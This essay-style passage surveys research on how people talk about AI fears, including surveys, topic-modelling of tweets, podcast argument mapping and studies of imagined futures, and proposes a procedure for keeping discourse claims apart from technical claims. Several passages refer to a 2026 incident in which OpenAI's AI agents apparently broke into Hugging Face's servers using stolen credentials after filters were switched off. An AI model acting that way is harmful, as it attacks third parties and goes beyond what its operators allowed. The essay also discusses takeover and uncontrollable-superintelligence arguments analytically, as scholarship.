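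In *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, Sassower (2022) treats the essay as Latour's self-criticism. Latour compared academics unfavourably with military experts, who learn from past mistakes and prepare for new threats. In his view, critics of science had learned to question claims that sounded too certain, but were slow to notice that too much doubt had become the greater danger.

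Latour's worry applies to some doubts about AI better than to others. Someone who dismisses the records of the Hugging Face break-in as a story that suits OpenAI is doing roughly what he feared. His worry doesn't apply to doubts that AI will cause human extinction, because extinction is a forecast, not an established fact. Companies could misuse critique too. For example, an employer whose hiring software rejects black applicants could say that every measure of bias is a social construction.

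Latour wanted critics to study *matters of concern* instead of bare matters of fact, by describing everything that sustains a fact and makes it matter to people. For the break-in, that would include the stolen credentials, the filters that OpenAI's staff had switched off, the coming share sale and the headlines. This approach improves on Collins's fire because it includes the software's behaviour. It is less helpful when two accounts of that behaviour conflict, since somebody still has to check which is right.

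*Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, a discourse researcher's reply to Latour, argues that critique still needs precise empirical work. Recent research on how people talk about AI gives some idea of what such work can achieve.

### Asking people what they fear

Szollosy inferred the public's anxieties mainly from films and headlines, whereas Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people online. They ran the survey before ChatGPT existed and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. They wrote one statement for each of the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI.

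| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and social life (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Strengthen our military (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Make computers more powerful than us (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
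| Become better company than people (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Let us live forever (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

The researchers had expected people to like two of the hopes, a stronger military and a perfect friend, but more survey respondents were concerned than excited about each. A scholar who had only read the stories would not have learned this.

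It also provides a little evidence about where the fear comes from. Among poorer and less educated respondents, 39 percent had heard of the idea of an uprising, compared with 47 percent of better-off and better-educated respondents. One might expect the opposite if tabloids spread the idea, because British tabloids often illustrate news about AI with the Terminator and the researchers thought the first group would see more of this. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. This doesn't show that films had no influence, because people don't always remember where they got an idea.

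Some of Cave and colleagues' conclusions go beyond their survey answers. Thirty-six people described AI with a short expression of anxiety, such as "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues suggest that answers like these come from people who see AI as inevitably or inherently bad, but one word is weak evidence for that. They also worry that people who imagine robots will think about killer robots instead of "the real-world challenge of algorithmic bias". This wording treats one danger as more real than the other, which a survey of public opinion can't establish. They are more careful elsewhere, writing that whether a fear counts as extreme depends on one's standpoint because experts disagree.

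### A million tweets and 57 interviews

A survey can cover only the statements its designers think of. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) instead used a program to find the topics in 371,312 English newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts. The program turned each word into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts, and then looked for clusters. The researchers labelled the clusters themselves. They called one from Twitter "existential risk" because the nearest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out".

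Cave and Dihal had argued from novels and films that hopes and fears about AI come in pairs, and the presence of "utopia" in that list puts the two together in ordinary tweets as well. But the program groups words only by whether people use them in similar contexts. Enthusiasts and pessimists who argue with each other online would produce the same cluster even if their feelings had nothing in common.

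The researchers also conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. A manager they call Diana said of her first real conversation with an AI system, "I mean, I love it, but it scares me at the same time." That sentence would be hard to classify for a program that sorts texts into hopeful and fearful ones, so the interviews help explain the clusters. Because the researchers found their few dozen interviewees on LinkedIn, the clusters are also useful for checking whether those people were talking about the same things as everyone else.

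Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning can backfire. When someone says that governments must regulate the AI industry because superintelligence is coming, investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming and put money into the industry. The best-known example is Sam Altman's remark that Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. One executive's remark is weak evidence for a general pattern, but the pattern would be worth knowing about whether or not Yudkowsky is right about the danger.

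The researchers state most of the study's limits themselves. All the material is in English, the interviewees volunteered, and one person coded the interviews. The researchers also say their methods can't support strong claims about what causes the way people talk about AI or what follows from it.

### Where two arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find the exact points on which informed people differ. They used 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, in which he interviews scientists, executives and others. A group of language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises behind them. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find premises that could not both be true, and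 set aside any disagreement that would disappear once another was settled.

The table shows the results for existential risk. If people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it, the two columns would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
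| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but have different expectations of AI. LeCun expects it to improve gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence and that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Culture might well have influenced these expectations, but they are about machines, and research on machines could change them.

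Koçak and colleagues point out that their results table would look different if people disagreed mainly because of their moral values. Because speakers may leave their values unsaid, the researchers had the models fill in unstated premises, and found that 42.5 percent of the value judgements were unstated. Using the same method on conversations about AI companions, they found more disagreement about values than expected. This suggests the method can detect such disputes, though the sample was too small to be sure.

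The low figure for current facts is harder to interpret because the models recorded a disagreement only when two people made conflicting claims about the same thing. If a pessimist describes a break-in and an optimist never mentions it, the models record no disagreement. People usually displace evidence by leaving it out, so this method would miss most displacement.

The choice of podcast may also matter. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, compare researchers who work on AI's social harms with those who work on keeping powerful AI under control. They argue that the groups disagree about values as well as about how likely uncontrollable AI is. One group tends to want the greatest good for the most people, including future generations, while the other gives priority to people who are already most burdened. If few of Fridman's guests come from the group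 that prioritizes the most burdened, his podcast would make values look less important than they are.

The researchers don't judge whether any premise is true or make claims about why speakers argue as they do, which makes their map useful to both sides. Someone who wants to know whether LeCun is right can take his premises from it and check them.

### Imagined futures

A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a shared picture of a future with a technology that guides institutions, funding and law. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for such pictures in three short texts: a statement of the problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). For each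 text, they asked what future it advocates, how it describes society, what role it gives science, and how much it presents as still open to human choice.

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts describe the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy on offer. MIRI's remedy is a worldwide halt, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is control by the communities that technology affects. The comparison is a good example of symmetry because it applies the same questions to the alarmed, the enthusiastic and the critical. Three texts are too few to describe three movements, as Oldenburg and Papyshev more or less acknowledge when they call their analysis a snapshot.

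They see fatalism in all three texts, which is a questionable description of a warning like MIRI's. A doctor who says an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and whether she is right depends on the infection. They also want governments to concentrate on observable outcomes rather than speculative scenarios. This is good advice if early failures are small enough to learn from, but terrible advice if the first serious failure can't be undone. The recommendation therefore depends on a forecast about AI, and the three texts can't show which forecast is right.

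Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such pictures reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Bareis and Ackerl are more confident that the story of catastrophic AI already influences policy. They mention a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A speech can show that an idea reached a politician, but a researcher would need drafts, minutes or interviews to show that the idea changed a law.

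### Asking whether a warning is true

Most studies of discourse leave truth aside, but *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) puts it first. The paper uses the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's three tests of a statement: whether it is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether it is right by shared norms. It applies them to the argument that AI more intelligent than people is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could wipe humanity out.

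Testing truth separately is much better than assuming the answer, but they rely on the philosophy of mind to decide it. In their view, a mind can't be reduced to the matter it depends on, much as a poem consists of stanzas and not of ink, so the idea of building an intelligence greater than ours from physical parts is confused. This may be a reasonable objection to some claims about machine consciousness, but it doesn't tell us what a machine can do. It would not have helped predict whether AI agents could get into Hugging Face's servers, for example.

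When the same people judge truth and motive, a low opinion of one easily leads to a low opinion of the other. After finding the argument faulty, Westerstrand and colleagues ask whether the people who make it are sincere, and note that several of them run companies that would profit. They concede that some proponents probably believe what they say. People often sincerely believe faulty arguments, so a mistake is poor evidence of dishonesty.

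### What differences between countries can show

*Scary Robots* covered only Britain, and Cave and colleagues warned against applying its results to other countries. They cited evidence that people in Japan and South Korea were much more positive about AI as a friend, an idea that worried more British respondents than it excited.

Differences like this are good evidence that something besides the technology affects how people feel. A perfect artificial friend would be much the same machine in Japan as in Britain, so the machine alone can't explain why people in one country like the idea better. The pattern also fits the theory that Western stories about robot monsters make Westerners anxious.

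But it fits other explanations equally well. Countries also differ in income growth, trust in government, age and the jobs people do. People in some countries also choose the ends of a rating scale more readily. To find out how much stories matter, researchers would have to compare people who live in the same country and do similar jobs but grew up with different films.

Opinion surveys also can't show which countries are right. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany has closed all its reactors, but comparing opinion polls in the two countries wouldn't show how often reactors melt down. A hopeful country and a worried one could both be right about how AI will affect them, if it gives people in one medical advice they previously lacked and eliminates office jobs in the other. But the risk of human extinction is the same for everyone, so if Americans think it is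 high and Indonesians think it is low, at least one group is mistaken.

Repeated surveys would be more informative. Suppose pollsters had asked the same questions in many countries in June and August 2026, before and after the news of the Hugging Face break-in. If nervousness had risen only where newspapers sensationalized it, that would suggest that people were reacting to the coverage. A rise everywhere, including where reporting was sober, would suggest that they were reacting to the event, though their reaction could still be too strong or too weak.

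### A way to keep the questions apart

These studies suggest a procedure that a scholar, an editor or a government office could follow with any text about fear of AI:

1. Split the text into separate claims, including any that it only implies. Two people should do this independently and compare their lists.
2. Label each claim by kind: what people say, why they believe it, what an AI system does or will do, or what is good or bad.
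3. Write down what evidence each claim needs before looking at any.
4. Have people who study discourse judge the claims about discourse and belief, and people who test AI systems judge the claims about the systems. Neither group should see the other's verdicts until it has finished.
5. For every verdict, state what finding would change it.

Implied claims need the most care because arguments often depend most on them. In the podcast study, about a third of the causal claims were unstated. A sentence such as "this panic distracts us from real harms" mentions no AI system, but "panic" and "real" both imply that the feared harm is small. A researcher has to write that claim down before anyone can ask for evidence of it.

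Separate judges would prevent the problem in the Habermasian study, where doubts about an argument became doubts about the people making it. The technical judges should see the claims without names or colourful adjectives, since people hear a warning from Dario Amodei differently from the same warning by a graduate student. They also need standards for assessing behavioural tests, such as proper controls and a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

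The technical judges will have opinions, so the panel should include people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't. They may never agree. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months and hardly converged. If the panel can't agree, it should report the range of opinion and the question its members disagree on. "We can't tell yet" is an acceptable verdict on a claim about future AI, and it doesn't justify settling the question by analysing metaphors.

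A newspaper columnist on a deadline doesn't have time for the full procedure, but could still underline each claim about what AI systems can do and check that something other than a remark about human nature supports it.

### One passage, four claims

A short passage in Anthis and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, is suitable for a trial. It concerns two *frames*, or ready-made ways of making sense of something. In the "bottom-up" frame, an AI system's abilities emerge from data and computing power, while in the "top-down" frame, experts write the rules. According to the passage, the popular bottom-up frame "may be leading to more fears of unpredictability from AI systems" and may also encourage investors and entrepreneurs, who expect "seemingly emergent capabilities".

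| Claim | Kind | Evidence needed | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bottom-up frame is popular | What people say | Counts from newspapers and social media | A fall in its use since mid-2024 |
| It makes people more afraid that AI is unpredictable | Why people believe it | An experiment that describes one system in two ways | Equal fear in both groups |
| It encourages people to fund and build AI | Why people act | An experiment with investors, or funding records | Equal investment under both descriptions |
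| AI systems are hard to predict (implied) | What the systems do | Developers' forecasts, compared with what their models then do | Forecasts that prove accurate, including for rare failures |

A discourse scholar could probably accept that the frame is popular, though the newspaper articles end in June 2024 and the tweets a year earlier. The two claims about its effects remain open. The researchers were right to write "may" in both, because their study could not test causes. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky is weak evidence that talk of powerful AI attracts entrepreneurs, but we can learn little from it about this particular frame.

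A reader needs to know whether AI systems are hard to predict before deciding what to make of the fear, and the passage doesn't cover this. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would attack Hugging Face, though its own training records contained signs of trouble. Technical judges might reasonably conclude that developers can foresee a general tendency better than a particular attack. They would have to revise that view if a company correctly predicted in writing which serious failures its next model would have.

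They would also have to look at "seemingly". The word suggests that the abilities might only appear to emerge, and researchers disagree about this. Some think new abilities arrive suddenly as models grow, while others think the jumps are partly an illusion created by scoring answers as simply right or wrong, which hides gradual improvement. A study of newspapers and interviews can't settle the matter, so using the word requires separate evidence.

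The trial also shows why a frame can cause a fear without discrediting it. Engineers do train modern AI models on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Patients who learn that their surgeon has never performed an operation will become more anxious, and they have good reason to. If the bottom-up frame makes people more anxious because they learn something true from it about how AI works, they could have good reason too. To separate the effect of the facts from that of the wording, experimenters would have to give both groups the same facts in different words.

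The passage doesn't displace evidence, because it never says the fear is unfounded. A journalist could easily turn it into the headline "Fear of unpredictable AI is just a matter of framing". The word "just" would add the claim that the systems themselves give people no reason to be afraid, and the journalist would need the developers' forecasts and test results to support that claim.
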